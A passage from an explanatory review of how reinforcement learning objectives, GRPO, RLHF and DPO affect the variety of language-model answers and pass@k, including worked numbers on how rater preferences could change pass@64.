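This changes which problems count most. Under the ordinary objective, raising a success rate from 1% to 2% counts as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. The slope of log p is 1/p, so the new objective gives a small improvement at 1% about 50 times the weight of an equal improvement at 50%. The change takes one line of code, which divides by the number of correct answers in a group of attempts instead of the total number of attempts. With a limited number of attempts, the algorithm can include only the first terms of the sum. A problem also contributes nothing to training if every attempt fails, which happens 85% of the time with 16 attempts and a success rate of 1%.

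The researchers trained two Qwen3 base models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They compared their method with GRPO, a common algorithm that scores each answer against others to the same prompt. On four tests, GRPO again lowered pass@k at large k. Their method did at least as well as GRPO with one attempt, and improved pass@k over both the base model and GRPO in seven of the eight combinations of model and test.

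This is the clearest of these comparisons because the two methods used the same base models and training problems but different objectives. The loss of rare solutions therefore depends at least partly on how much weight the objective gives to problems the model seldom solves, and is not an inevitable result of reinforcement learning.

### What carries over to human feedback

In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that nobody had proved before, including the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified its computer-checked proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The full training process can therefore produce systems that exceed the human work they learn from, but these proofs don't show how much human feedback contributed.

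Nearly all the pass@k results come from training with verifiable rewards, so they aren't direct evidence about RLHF. RLHF should also push models towards fewer distinct answers, because it too maximises the average reward of a single answer. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They compared supervised fine-tuning with RLHF on summarising Reddit posts and following instructions, using models built on LLaMA 7B. For each of 500 inputs, they drew 16 answers at temperature 1 and measured how much the answers differed in wording and meaning, and whether they contradicted each other.

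RLHF substantially reduced the variety of answers to the same input, and on some measures it also made answers to different inputs more alike. But it did better than supervised fine-tuning on unfamiliar inputs, such as news articles for a model tuned on Reddit posts, and its advantage grew as the inputs became less like the training data. This supports the idea that human feedback teaches something more general than a fixed set of good answers. The evidence has two weaknesses. GPT-4 judged the answers, so some of the advantage may come from style, and for summaries the RLHF models had also learned from about 64,000 human comparisons that weren't used to train the supervised models.

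Preference training isn't always what makes a model's answers less varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) followed two related lines of models through fine-tuning, DPO and verifiable rewards. The line trained to reason at length lost most of its variety in fine-tuning, while the line trained for ordinary chat lost it in DPO. On three mathematics and programming tasks, DPO slightly increased the variety of the reasoning model's answers.

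A model can lose variety without losing ability. If tuning removes only wrong answers, pass@k stays the same or rises. Users want this when a question has one right answer. But less variety is a drawback for stories and brainstorming, where a user may ask for several answers in order to get different ones.

The evidence for expansion carries over less well because it depends on rewarding rare correct answers, which human raters may not recognise as reliably as automatic checks do. Suppose a model answers a question correctly 1% of the time and otherwise repeats a popular mistake, so its pass@64 is 47%. If 60% of raters prefer the right answer to the mistake and β is 0.5, the reweighting formula raises the right answer's probability to 2.2% and pass@64 to 76%. If only 40% prefer it, pass@64 falls to 25%.

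Researchers could measure this on questions with known answers by drawing many responses from checkpoints saved just before and just after the preference stage. If pass@1 rose and pass@64 did not, human feedback would have made the model more reliable without extending the range of questions it can answer. The added reliability would still matter to chatbot users, who usually read one answer and have no automatic way to pick the best of 64.
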